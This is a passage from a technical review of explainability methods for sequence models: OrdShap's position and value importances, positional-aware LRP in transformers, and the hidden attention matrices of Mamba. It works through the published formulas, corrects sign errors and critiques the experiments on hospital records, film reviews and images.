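Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with everything masked. The algorithm first averages the outputs for each subset over the sampled orders and runs KernelSHAP on the averages to get the value importances $\alpha_i$. It then fits the slopes $\beta_i$ to what remains. Every model run provides information about all the elements, so roughly $KL$ runs are enough.

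Hill and colleagues' published constraint on the sum of the value importances has a sign error. It adds the masked output to the average output, but should subtract it, as their proof does. If the average output were 0.7 and the masked output 0.4, the value importances should sum to 0.3, but the published constraint gives 1.1.

The theorem behind this algorithm covers only the value importances, and the fitted slopes can differ from the slopes of the matrix. In the extreme case of the hat and bag, both fitted slopes are 0 instead of +1.5 and −1.5, because the fit leaves out the complete sequence and the output is always 0 unless both items are present. In the six-item game, an exact fit gives each hat 0.303 instead of 0.3, but for a hat and a bag among 150 items it would give slopes more than 60 per cent too steep. In practice, the sampling should offset most of this error, since Hill and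 colleagues draw subsets uniformly at random. Nearly all such subsets contain about half the elements, which happens to bring the slope close to its defined value.

Their run times, averaged over 200 inputs, were:

| Method | MIMIC-III, length of stay | eICU, length of stay | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.68 s | 0.69 s | 1.85 s |
| OrdShap, least squares | 27 s | 29 s | 55 s |
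| OrdShap, sampling | 1,369 s | 2,471 s | 680 s |

MIMIC-III and eICU are collections of American intensive-care records. Half a minute per record is acceptable for studying a few hundred patients, but the full matrix takes 41 minutes for one eICU record, or more than five days for 200. Hill and colleagues used the least-squares version in their experiments unless they stated otherwise.

### Moving the high-scoring elements

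Hill and colleagues trained small BERT models on each hospital collection to predict death and a stay of three days or more. They also used an existing DistilBERT model that classifies IMDB film reviews, and treated each sentence as one element. They explained 200 test inputs for each of the five tasks.

To test position importance, they picked the elements with the largest scores and moved them to the end of the sequence if the score was positive or to the beginning if it was negative. A good set of scores should raise the model's probability for its original prediction. They did the same with the scores of other explainers and summarised the results as an area under the curve:

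| Task | OrdShap position importance | Best other explainer | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, mortality | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| IMDB | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

On the eICU tasks, the gaps are many times the standard errors, which are about 0.005 to 0.02. This is good evidence that slopes estimated from random orders predict the effect of deliberate moves, at least for these models. The small gap on IMDB is consistent with a classifier that responds little to sentence order.

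The comparison with other explainers is less informative. A positive KernelSHAP score means that an element's presence supports the prediction, so there's no reason moving it to the end should help. The random scores aren't a neutral comparison either, because Hill and colleagues drew them between 0 and 1, which made them all positive and moved every selected element to the end.

A stronger baseline would move the entries one at a time, first to the beginning and then to the end, and record which move raised the prediction. This takes about 300 model runs for a record of 150 entries. If this baseline did as well as OrdShap, averaging over subsets would add little for deciding where to move entries.

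### Inclusion and exclusion scores

The test for value importance measures how often the model still makes its original prediction after the sequence is altered. Inclusion keeps only the elements that an explainer ranks highest, so a high score is better, while exclusion masks those elements, so a low score is better. Hill and colleagues also shuffled each altered sequence ten times and averaged the results.

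| Task | Inclusion: OrdShap | Best other | Exclusion: OrdShap | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.573 | 0.614 |
| eICU, mortality | 0.809 | 0.804 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.899 | 0.898 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.472 | 0.481 |
| IMDB | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.779 | 0.766 |

OrdShap has the best result in nine of the ten comparisons, and KernelSHAP wins on exclusion for IMDB. But most of the margins are tiny, and no inclusion margin is larger than 0.007, while the standard errors are about 0.01. The largest exclusion margin is 0.041, with standard errors of 0.028 for OrdShap and 0.025 for DeepLIFT, the runner-up. Every explainer scored the same inputs, so a paired comparison could reveal a clearer difference. The nine wins are also not independent, because the two tasks in each hospital collection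 draw on the same records.

The shuffling step favours OrdShap because value importance is averaged over random orders and the test measures performance over random orders, while the other explainers scored each sequence only in its original order. A second pair of scores, which tracks the model's probability instead of its agreement with the original prediction, includes the same step and gives the same nine wins out of ten. These results support only the claim that averaging over orders helps slightly when the ranking has to hold up under shuffling. They can't show that value importance better identifies what matters in the patient record's original order. Like other removal tests, they also depend on how the model responds to masks.

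### Seven tokens with known values

The synthetic experiment is a cleaner check because Hill and colleagues wrote the models themselves. They generated 200 sequences of ten tokens. At position $\ell$, token A has the value $0.1\ell^2+2$ and B has the value $0.1\ell^2$. C always has the value 2, and D always has the value 0. Three more tokens have the values of A, B and C with the sign reversed. One model adds up the ten values, and another passes the sum through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1.

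Ordinary scores can't identify the tokens. In the additive model, A in fourth place and B in sixth place are both worth 3.6. With masked tokens worth nothing, OrdShap's scores follow directly from the formulas:

| Token | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.85 | 1.1 |
| B | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The three negative tokens have the same scores with the signs reversed, so all seven scores are distinct. Hill and colleagues found that the scores also separated the tokens in the sigmoid model, where each token's effect depends on the others.

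The result needs careful reading even here, because value importance is an element's importance at an average place and so still includes the average effect of position. B's value importance is nearly twice C's, although B's worth comes entirely from its place and C's does not depend on place. The score for content depends on the reference place, as in the two-factor example with A and B.

The straight line also fits B's curve imperfectly. In first place it predicts a contribution of −1.1, but the true contribution is +0.1, so even the sign is wrong. The error is worse for an effect that peaks in the middle. If an element contributes 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 in five successive places, its slope is 0, the same as for an element that contributes 0.8 everywhere. A position importance of 0 therefore means only that the element's contribution has no overall trend towards the beginning or the end.

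Effects tied to particular positions are not unusual. A binding motif, for example, requires certain amino acids in certain positions. PoSHAP's table can show such a pattern because it keeps a separate average for each position. OrdShap's matrix can show it too, but the least-squares algorithm does not compute the matrix. Reporting the difference between the largest and smallest values in each row of the matrix, alongside the slope, would reveal a peak that the slope misses, but it would require the slower sampling algorithm.

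### The glucose test and potassium chloride

The model predicted that the intensive-care patient with the glucose test would stay less than three days, so positive scores count towards a short stay. Many of the drugs, including potassium chloride, had high value importance. Potassium chloride's slightly negative slope is consistent with its relatively low KernelSHAP score.

Hill and colleagues' account of the bedside glucose test is harder to follow. They write that a late test indicates a longer stay, so the slope should be negative and lateness should lower the test's KernelSHAP score. Yet they explain the test's high KernelSHAP score by its lateness. This explanation works if "high" means a large negative score. Otherwise, they may have reversed the direction, as they did for the hat.

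Moving only the glucose test to the first quarter of the record and rerunning the model would directly show whether the test's lateness raised or lowered the probability of a short stay for this patient. Hill and colleagues instead interpret the scores by whether they make medical sense. That is weak evidence, because a routine test can be given a plausible medical explanation in either direction. Medical plausibility also can't establish that the importance is "mainly" positional, since that claim requires reporting how much the score changes across the record.

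### Orders that never occur

OrdShap computes its scores largely from the model's outputs on sequences that no hospital would record. Suppose a record contains ten separate pairs of entries that must come in a fixed order, such as a scan request and the scan. A random order gets each pair right half the time, so only one order in 1,024 gets all ten right. The rest are unlike anything in the model's training data, and masking many of their entries makes them even more so.

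Hase and colleagues object that outputs on unfamiliar inputs depend partly on accidents of training. This objection is especially strong against OrdShap because it averages such outputs into both scores. When shuffling the glucose patient's record changed the prediction to a longer stay, the model may have been using clinical order, or it may have treated a jumbled record as a sign of a complicated case. The reordering tests can't distinguish these explanations because they also use sequences with entries out of place.

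How serious the problem is depends on the question. An engineer may want to know how the model would behave if a new software system listed entries in a different order. OrdShap suits that question because it measures the model's response to unfamiliar sequences. A doctor may instead ask whether it mattered that a patient had a test late rather than early. Answering that requires comparing records that could exist, and an average dominated by impossible orders may give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for the effect.

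Using only plausible orders, an obvious remedy, weakens the method. If the rules of the game prevented anyone from drawing a bag before a hat, only the observed order would remain. The scores for the hat and bag would go back to 0, and there would be no slope to compute. With partial restrictions, some cells of the matrix would be empty and the rest would average over different numbers of orders, so the theorem about value importance would no longer apply as stated.

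A practical compromise is to run OrdShap twice, once with all orders and once with limited moves, such as swapping neighbouring entries that staff could have recorded in either order. If an entry's slope has the same sign in both runs, the impossible orders probably aren't responsible for it. PoSHAP avoids the problem because it never moves an element, but it has to rely on whatever arrangements the dataset contains, and these also differ in other content. In their discussion of limitations, Hill and colleagues mention only how much computation OrdShap needs.

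### Visits, intervals and fixed subsequences

In their appendix, Hill and colleagues relax the assumption that position is a simple count from first to last. When they replace the count with a time index for each visit, the matrix has one column per visit, and the slope measures the change per unit of time.

The printed formula for this version needs a correction because it adds up the scores for all the places in a visit, while Hill and colleagues describe the result as an average. Suppose nine entries fall into three visits of one, four and four entries, at times 1, 3 and 9, and one particular entry contributes 1 wherever it is placed. The formula gives that entry scores of 1, 4 and 4 for the three visits, and a slope of about 0.29, although its position has no effect. Dividing each score by the number of places in that visit gives 1, 1 and 1, and a slope of 0.

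The extension changes how the analyst labels the places but not which sequences the model receives. The formula still runs over every order of the entries, so a treatment can still come before the admission. Hill and colleagues say the appendix covers fixed subsequences, but it treats the entries within a visit as interchangeable, which is the opposite of keeping them in a fixed order.

An analyst who needs to keep several entries in order can treat them as a single element, as Hill and colleagues did with film reviews, moving each sentence while keeping its words in order. In a hospital record, a glucose test and the insulin that followed it could move together. This removes some impossible orders and reduces the number of elements, but each block gets only one value importance and one slope, so the analyst can't tell which entry is responsible for them.

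## Tracing relevance into positional encodings

OrdShap must run the model on many rearranged sequences, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one run on the original. Bakish and colleagues argue that existing versions of LRP for transformers lose part of the output score when propagating it back to the input, because they assign relevance only to the token embeddings, not to the positional encodings.

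Bakish and colleagues' method, positional-aware LRP (PA-LRP), assigns a share of the relevance to the positional encodings. The June 2025 preprint gives the full rules and results, and the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025 makes the same claims.

### How AttnLRP handles attention

PA-LRP takes all its rules except those for position from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which is also its main point of comparison. AttnLRP extended LRP to attention layers, where the network multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. An attention layer multiplies its attention weights by the value vectors, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The half that reaches the weights goes back through the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, and is then split equally between the queries and the keys.

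You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the softmax step. If element $j$ has score $Z_j$ and weight $A_j$, its score receives

$$\mathcal R(Z_j)=Z_j\Big(\mathcal R(A_j)-A_j\sum_k \mathcal R(A_k)\Big).$$

This step does not keep the total relevance constant. Suppose two elements each have a score of 2 and therefore a weight of 0.5, and the relevances of their weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The relevances of the scores are then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 and 2 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.4, which sum to 0 instead of 0.8. If both scores were 20, the weights would be the same, but the relevances of the scores would be 4 and −4.

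An older rule, CP-LRP, avoids the softmax: it treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance through the values. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) compared CP-LRP with AttnLRP's softmax rule on vision transformers and found that CP-LRP retained 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's rule.

CP-LRP bypasses the attention scores, so it can't pass any relevance to rotary encoding or ALiBi. *RoVE* (2026) points out that rotary encoding changes only the comparison between queries and keys, so the values carry no positional information of their own. The same is true of ALiBi.

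### Position as a separate input

LRP for transformers normally treats the input as a list of token embeddings. PA-LRP replaces each embedding $E_i$ with a pair,

$$\big(E_i,\;(P_{i,1},\dots,P_{i,K})\big),$$

where $P_{i,k}$ is the positional encoding of element $i$ in layer $k$. Each encoding acts as a sink, a place where relevance stops. Learned and sinusoidal encodings enter the network once and need one sink. Rotary encoding and ALiBi act in every layer, so they need one sink per layer.

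With a learned encoding, the network receives the sum $z_i=E_i+P_i$. PA-LRP divides the relevance of this sum in proportion to its two parts:

$$\mathcal R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{\mathcal R(z_i)}{E_i+P_i+\epsilon}.$$

The rule applies to each coordinate separately. If the embedding is 2 in one coordinate, the encoding is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 0.9, the token gets 0.6 and the position gets 0.3. Reporting only the token's 0.6 loses a third of the relevance, the violation of conservation that Bakish and colleagues prove for such models. Stopping at the sum keeps the whole 0.9 but doesn't divide it between token and position. The same rule applies to sinusoidal encodings, with values from the sine and cosine formula in place of the learned ones.

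Rotary encoding multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix, so PA-LRP applies AttnLRP's rule for products. Let $T_{i,k}$ be the rotation for element $i$ in layer $k$, and let $\tilde Q_i$ and $\tilde K_i$ be the rotated query and key. Then

$$\mathcal R(T_{i,k})=\tfrac12\mathcal R(\tilde Q_i)+\tfrac12\mathcal R(\tilde K_i).$$

If 0.4 arrives at the rotated query and 0.2 at the rotated key, the rotation gets 0.3.

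For ALiBi, PA-LRP first uses the rule for sums to divide the relevance of each attention score between its content part and its distance term. Because the distance is $i-j$, it then divides the distance term's share between the two positions in proportion to $i$ and $-j$. If the distance term for positions 10 and 8 has a relevance of 1, position 10 gets 5 and position 8 gets −4. The printed rule omits the minus sign, so position 8 gets +4 and the total becomes 9 instead of 1. Even with the correct sign, the result depends on where the numbering starts. If it starts at 0 instead of 1, the same two elements are at positions 9 and 7 and get 4.5 and −3.5.

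To produce a final score for each token, PA-LRP adds up the positive relevance from every coordinate and every sink:

$$\mathcal R_i=\sum_d \mathcal R(E_i[d])^{+}+\sum_k\sum_{d'}\mathcal R(P_{i,k}[d'])^{+}.$$

The superscript plus sign replaces negative values with 0. (The printed formula sums the embeddings and encodings, but the text makes clear that it should sum their relevance.) Bakish and colleagues drop the negative values so that negative contributions in the final layers can't cancel positive ones elsewhere. But this breaks the conservation that motivated the method. If two coordinates have relevances of 0.6 and −0.5, they add 0.6 to the final score instead of their true total of 0.1. A reader also can't tell from the final score whether an element's position counted against the prediction.

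### A constant that could belong to either part

The additive rule has a deeper problem, which Bakish and colleagues do not discuss. The objection comes from working through the arithmetic, not from a published critique. An engineer could subtract 1 from one coordinate of every token embedding and add 1 to the same coordinate of every positional encoding. Every sum would stay the same, so the model would return the same output for every possible input. The division of relevance would change:

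| | Embedding | Encoding | Sum | Token relevance | Positional relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After moving 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| After moving 3 | −1 | 4 | 3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

The prediction seems to depend mainly on the token in the first row and mainly on position in the second. Moving a constant of 3 also changes the final score, because dropping the −0.3 leaves 1.2 instead of 0.9.

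This can happen in real models such as vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and normally add the same bias vector to every patch embedding. Moving that vector into the positional encodings would leave every prediction the same but change the share of relevance that PA-LRP assigns to position.

ALiBi has a similar ambiguity. Adding a constant to all the scores for one query doesn't change the softmax output, so a penalty for distance gives the same weights as a bonus that grows at the same rate with position. For example, suppose the slope is 1/2 and an element at position 8, two positions before the query, has a content score of 3. The penalty is −1, so the total score is 2, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives 1.5 to content and −0.5 to position. With the bonus, which is 4, the total is 7, and the same relevance divides into 0.43 for content and 0.57 for position.

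Integrated gradients avoids the problem for added encodings if the baseline is a real token at a real position. Suppose the output rises by 0.3 for each unit of the coordinate in the table, and the baseline has a token embedding of 0.5 and a position encoding of 0.7. Integrated gradients gives the token 0.3 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.45 and the position 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09. Moving a constant of 1 from the embeddings to the encodings changes the embeddings to 1 and −0.5 and the encodings to 2 and 1.7. The differences are still 1.5 and 0.3, so the scores are the same. This also holds for nonlinear models, because the move doesn't change the sum of embedding and encoding at any point along the path, so the gradients don't change either. A baseline of zeros doesn't avoid the problem, because the token and position scores are 0.6 and 0.3 before the move and 0.3 and 0.6 after it.

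The scores still depend on the chosen reference token and position, but an analyst can report that choice, whereas training determines arbitrarily whether a constant ends up in the token embeddings or the positional encodings. An easier fix is to subtract the average positional encoding from the encoding at every position and add it to each token embedding before applying PA-LRP. This makes the scores consistent, although crediting the average to the tokens is itself a convention.

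Integrated gradients also has weaknesses. You et al. compared explainers on BERT with leave-one-out scores, which measure how masking one token changes the output. On two sentiment datasets, the correlations were −0.05 and 0.00 for integrated gradients and 0.22 and 0.25 for AttnLRP. Leave-one-out is imperfect because it gives low scores to tokens with overlapping information, but correlations near zero are a reason not to rely on integrated gradients alone.

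### Rotary encoding gets half by rule

With rotary encoding, the problem is that the share of relevance that goes to position is fixed in advance, not that a constant can be moved. At each layer, the rotation receives exactly half of the relevance that reaches the rotated query and key, however much it affects the attention score. Even an element at position 0, which the rotation leaves unchanged, passes half of this relevance to its position.

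Because each multiplication splits relevance in half, the scores also depend on how the programmer groups the calculation. You et al. demonstrate this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, whose relevance is 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12, respectively. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. They also trained two small image classifiers that compute the same function with different groupings, and the two classifiers' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

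The product in a rotary attention score can also be grouped in more than one way. A network can rotate the query and key separately, or rotate only the key by the difference between their positions, and the score is the same. Under the product rule, the rotations receive half of the relevance in the first case and a quarter in the second.

The share of relevance assigned to position also depends on the number of layers. Half of an attention layer's relevance goes to the attention weights, and half of that goes to the rotations, so the rotations receive a quarter if the softmax step loses nothing. Suppose a fifth of the relevance enters attention at each layer and the rest bypasses it. The rotations then absorb 5 per cent of the relevance that reaches each layer. After 32 layers, the number in LLaMA-2 7B, the tokens have 19 per cent left and position has 81 per cent, whatever the text. Real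 shares will differ because the softmax step doesn't conserve relevance, but they still partly reflect the number of layers.

Bakish and colleagues prove that PA-LRP conserves relevance for encodings inside attention, but the proof assumes that the underlying LRP method conserves relevance, and AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't meet that assumption. Conservation also can't show that half is the right share for position. Nishankar and colleagues treat rotary encoding as a fixed linear map, so all the relevance passes through to the query and key. Their rule conserves relevance just as well but assigns none to position.

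In each layer, before PA-LRP drops negative values, it assigns an element's rotation the same total relevance as the element's unrotated query and key. Its positional map therefore shows which places in the sequence received relevance through attention scores, summed over all layers. Content helps determine those scores, so a token's content can make it rank highly on the positional map.

### The two-token proof

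Bakish and colleagues also prove that standard rules can give every token a score of zero when a prediction relies on position alone. Their example has one attention layer with ALiBi and two tokens, each a single number. The query, key and value weights are zero, but each value includes a constant $b$. There is no softmax, so the distance terms are the attention weights. The second token gives the first a weight of 1 and itself a weight of 0, so its output is $b$.

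Standard LRP divides the relevance between the attention weights and the values. The values' share disappears because the usual rule ignores constants and the weights on the tokens are zero. The attention weights' share passes to the queries and keys, where it disappears for the same reason. Both tokens therefore score 0, an explanation Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful.

Zero is the correct score for the tokens, because the output is $b$ for every pair and replacing either token doesn't change it. The standard rules violate conservation because they fail to account for the output, but they don't overlook any influence of the tokens.

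The example also depends on leaving out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights sum to 1. Since both values equal $b$, the output would be $b$ at any distance, and position would have no effect.

PA-LRP would not account for the whole output either. If $b$ is 1, half of the relevance is still lost in the values. The other half goes to the distance between positions 2 and 1. With the corrected sign, this gives position 2 a score of 1 and position 1 a score of −0.5. Position 1 gets the negative score even though attention draws only on the first token.

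A less extreme case shows what usually happens to position in standard LRP. If the query and key weights stay at zero but the softmax is restored and ALiBi's normal penalty is used with a slope of 1, the earlier token has a weight of 0.27 and the later one 0.73. With values of 4 and 1, the output is 1.81, and CP-LRP gives the tokens relevance scores of 1.08 and 0.73. The explanation therefore includes position, but mixed into the token scores, as it was for elements A and B.

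### Results on language models

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on language models using generation and pruning tests. Generation usually builds up an input starting with its highest-ranked tokens, while pruning usually removes tokens starting with the lowest-ranked. The table shows the squared error between the model's outputs on the altered and original inputs, summarised over the whole process, so lower is better. The position-only variant ranks tokens by the relevance of their positional encodings alone.

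| Model and task | Test | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | Generation | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| | Pruning | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | Generation | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| | Pruning | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | Generation | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| | Pruning | 68.856 | 63.141 | 63.424 |
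| LLaMA-3 8B, next word | Generation | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |
| | Pruning | 42.003 | 40.800 | 40.735 |

The film-review models were fine-tuned on IMDB, while LLaMA-3 had no training for its tasks. PA-LRP lowers the error in seven of the eight rows. It also does better than AttnLRP on a second measure, the area under the activation curve, in every language test, though often by little. For generation on LLaMA-2, for example, the area rises from 0.779 to 0.796. Bakish and colleagues give no standard errors, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

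PA-LRP reduces the generation error on Tiny-LLaMA from 8.065 to 4.915, a fall of about 39 per cent. Bakish and colleagues wrongly give the improvement as 51.41 per cent, a headline figure that matches the position-only variant. PA-LRP's pruning error on Tiny-LLaMA is slightly higher than the baseline's, although they write that PA-LRP beats the baseline on every measure.

They interpret the position-only results as evidence that positional relevance carries much of the signal. But these models use rotary encoding, so the position-only variant may instead do well because it adds up, layer by layer, the relevance that reaches each element through attention scores. One could test this by ranking tokens by the relevance of their unrotated queries and keys in every layer, with no rotation sink. If that ranking did equally well, the gain would have little to do with position.

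The positive-only sum could also explain part of the gain. Without the separate sinks and their positive-only sum, PA-LRP's generation error on LLaMA-2 rises from 6.521 to 7.124 and its pruning error from 6.325 to 7.158. This reduced version still includes positional relevance, but it is worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. Bakish and colleagues do not test AttnLRP with the same positive-only sum over layers, so the source of the improvement is uncertain. They also do not compare PA-LRP with a fixed last-to-first ranking, which could do well on reviews that end with a verdict.

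### Results on images

The vision experiments use DeiT, a vision transformer with learned positional encodings, in three sizes. Positional relevance makes up 16.75 per cent of the total in the Tiny model, 22.39 per cent in Small and 9.22 per cent in Base, so leaving it out can discard a substantial part of the total. But we can't conclude from these percentages that position matters more to Small than to Base, because moving a constant between embeddings and encodings could change any of them.

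When Bakish and colleagues masked the least relevant patches first, PA-LRP preserved the models' predictions better than AttnLRP at every model size. The score for the predicted class rose from 52.2 to 55.0 for Base, from 50.7 to 53.5 for Small and from 43.8 to 50.1 for Tiny. When they masked the most relevant patches first, where a lower score is better, PA-LRP did better in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three. Those three included both comparisons for Tiny, where the score for the predicted class rose from 2.8 to 3.6. PA-LRP therefore seems better at identifying patches that matter little to the prediction, but not consistently better at finding the ones that matter most.

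PA-LRP's maps also cover objects more completely, with mean intersection over union between the highlighted area and the object rising by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Bakish and colleagues suggest that positional relevance captures structure and wider regions of the image. They also suggest, but do not test, that it may be stronger for objects with a typical setting, such as boats on water.

Another explanation is that the positional part favours the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put the object. Nishankar and colleagues tested a similar preference on a different set of ImageNet photographs and found that a fixed bright spot in the centre, the same for every image, beat every explainer on two measures of overlap with the object. Adding such a control to the DeiT experiment would show how much of the gain could be achieved without explaining the model.

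Good maps can also come from an invalid division of relevance. When Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five newer vision transformers without special rules, the input relevance summed to zero on four and to about three times the output on the fifth. The highest-scoring pixel still fell inside the object in 80 to 98 per cent of images.

### Which route to trust

PA-LRP's rotary and ALiBi rules need relevance to pass through the attention scores, and You et al. identify the softmax on that route as a major source of error. For BERT on the shorter of their two text datasets, CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax, had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. Bypassing the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. On the longer film reviews, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.25.

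In removal tests, AttnLRP separated relevant from irrelevant tokens slightly better on the short texts, while CP-LRP did so on the reviews. An analyst who prefers CP-LRP can still combine it with PA-LRP's rule for learned or sinusoidal encodings, because that rule applies after the relevance has left the attention layers. For a rotary model, the analyst has to choose between CP-LRP, which is more stable, and getting a positional score.

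Newer architectures may need further rules. *RoVE* studies a form of rotary encoding that also rotates the values and then reverses the rotation on the output. The paper identifies the same operation in DeepSeek-V4. With this encoding, position affects the values as well as the attention scores, so PA-LRP's rule for queries and keys would miss part of its effect.

Other work from 2026 builds on AttnLRP. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses a closely related method in forecasting to assign relevance to the input values. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* applies AttnLRP's rules to models that combine images and text.

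### Keeping the two maps apart

By default, PA-LRP returns one score per token because its last step adds token and positional relevance. Someone who runs it on a hospital record therefore still gets a single number for the glucose test, although position is included in a different way. To separate token relevance from positional relevance, the analyst has to save both scores before they are added, preferably with their negative values.

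PA-LRP takes about as much compute as one backward pass, far less than OrdShap, but its positional score doesn't measure how the prediction changes with position. For example, a score of 0.3 for a glucose test at position 110 doesn't indicate whether the prediction would rise or fall if the test came earlier.

In a model with learned encodings, the analyst can check this by replacing the encoding for place 110 with the one for place 20, leaving the test's embedding unchanged, and running the model again. The change in output doesn't depend on where the model stores a constant, since only the difference between the two encodings matters. Two entries now share place 20 and none has place 110, which is unusual input for the model, but far less unusual than a completely shuffled record.

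## State-space models, where order is carried by the hidden state

An analyst can't run that last check on a state-space model, because the model has no encoding of place 110 to replace. A glucose test's place in the record is reflected only in how later updates have changed the hidden state.

### The selective recurrence

Mamba's core layer treats each coordinate of the token embeddings, called a channel, as a separate sequence. At step $t$ it updates a hidden state $h_t$ from the input $x_t$ and reads out $y_t$:

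$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t .$$

$\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\bar B_t$ how strongly the new input enters, and $C_t$ how the layer reads the state. In earlier state-space models such as S4, training fixes all three. Mamba computes them afresh from each input, which is why its recurrence is called selective. If $\hat x_t$ is the whole embedding at step $t$, then

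$$\Delta_t=\mathrm{softplus}(W_\Delta \hat x_t),\quad \bar A_t=\exp(\Delta_t A),\quad \bar B_t=\Delta_t W_B\hat x_t,\quad C_t=(W_C\hat x_t)^\top .$$

The softplus function keeps the step size $\Delta_t$ positive, and $A$ is negative, so every decay factor in $\bar A_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$ from content, so although researchers often describe it as a time interval, it reflects clock time only if the input includes clock time.

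Starting from an empty state and substituting each update into the next gives

$$y_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t} C_t\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j\,x_j .$$

An earlier input's weight at the output therefore includes the product of all the decay factors since it entered.

### An input that fades without moving

If the state is a single number and $\bar B$ and $C$ equal 1, an input of 8 followed by three steps with a decay of 0.5 contributes 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. As with element A, the content is 8 and the weight is 0.125. If the last of the three later inputs produces a decay of 0.1 instead, the contribution falls to 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, although the first input's content and position are the same.

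If $A$ is −1, a decay of 0.5 needs a step size of 0.69 and a decay of 0.1 needs 2.30. Multiplying the decays adds the step sizes, so changing one of three decays from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the total since the first input from 2.08 to 3.69. This total works as a distance to which each later element adds its own amount, whereas ALiBi's penalty grows by the same amount for every position. In Mamba, a hundred elements with a step size of 0.001 would weaken an early input by only about 10 per cent. The step size also multiplies $\bar B_t$, so an element that erases much of the state tends to contribute more strongly to it.

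This makes a clean split between position and content harder to define than with an added encoding, which an analyst can change without changing any token. In the example, an analyst could attribute the missing 0.8 to position, because an input at the end would not have decayed, or equally to the content of the last input, which set the decay. One option is to take 0.5 as a reference decay and attribute any deviation from it to the element that caused it. That choice is a convention, like the reference weight $w_0$, and a trained model would need a reference for every channel and every coordinate of the state.

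### The hidden attention matrices

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, collect the weights from the unrolled sum into a matrix,

$$\tilde\alpha_{i,j}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j ,$$

so that the layer's output is $y=\tilde\alpha x$. Each entry plays the part of an attention weight from element $i$ to the earlier element $j$. They interpret $C_i$ as a query, $\bar B_j$ as a key and the product of decays as a history term. There is no softmax, so the weights can be negative and a row need not sum to 1.

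The history term has no counterpart in a transformer. In an attention layer, changing one element can alter every weight in a row, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, but it does not change the ratio between the weights of two other elements. In Mamba, that ratio depends on the elements between them.

Ali and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that counts the current run of ones. After 1, 1, 1 the answer is 3, and after 1, 0, 1 it is 1. A single Mamba channel can do this by setting its decay to 0 whenever it reads a 0, which resets the count. They also prove that a single attention head without a positional encoding can't do it. The proof compares 0, 1, 1 with 1, 0, 1, which contain the same elements and end with the same one, so the head has to return the same answer for both. This shows that the recurrence supplies order information that attention lacks without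 a positional encoding, but it doesn't show that a head with one would fail.

The evidence about distance in the matrices comes mainly from averages and plots. Ali and colleagues found that in Vision Mamba, an image classifier, the patches nearest the class token (the extra element the model uses to make its prediction) had the most influence on it, averaged over the test set. This held for both placements of the token they examined. For language, they plotted matrices from Mamba-130M beside attention maps from Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text collection. The two looked similar, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. But the plots cover only the first 64 tokens, and they show rescaled absolute values for each Mamba matrix, which hides the signs and true sizes of the weights. The plots therefore can't establish how quickly influence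 fades in one model compared with the other.

To explain a prediction, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels and multiply the averages across layers to get one score per token. Averaging merges channels that forget quickly with channels that forget slowly, so the score doesn't show which channels carried a distant token. *LaTIM* (2025) similarly scores how much each token contributes to each other token inside Mamba.

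Positions in a hidden matrix may not match positions in the input either. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 370-million-parameter model on sentences such as one in which Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to their friend Lucas. They found evidence that a short convolution in layer 39, which mixes each token with the few before it, moves information about each name one token forward before the recurrence reads it. A high weight on the word after "Lucas" in that layer's matrix may therefore reflect "Lucas" itself, and an analyst who labels the columns with the input tokens would be off by one.

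### MambaLRP and its three repairs

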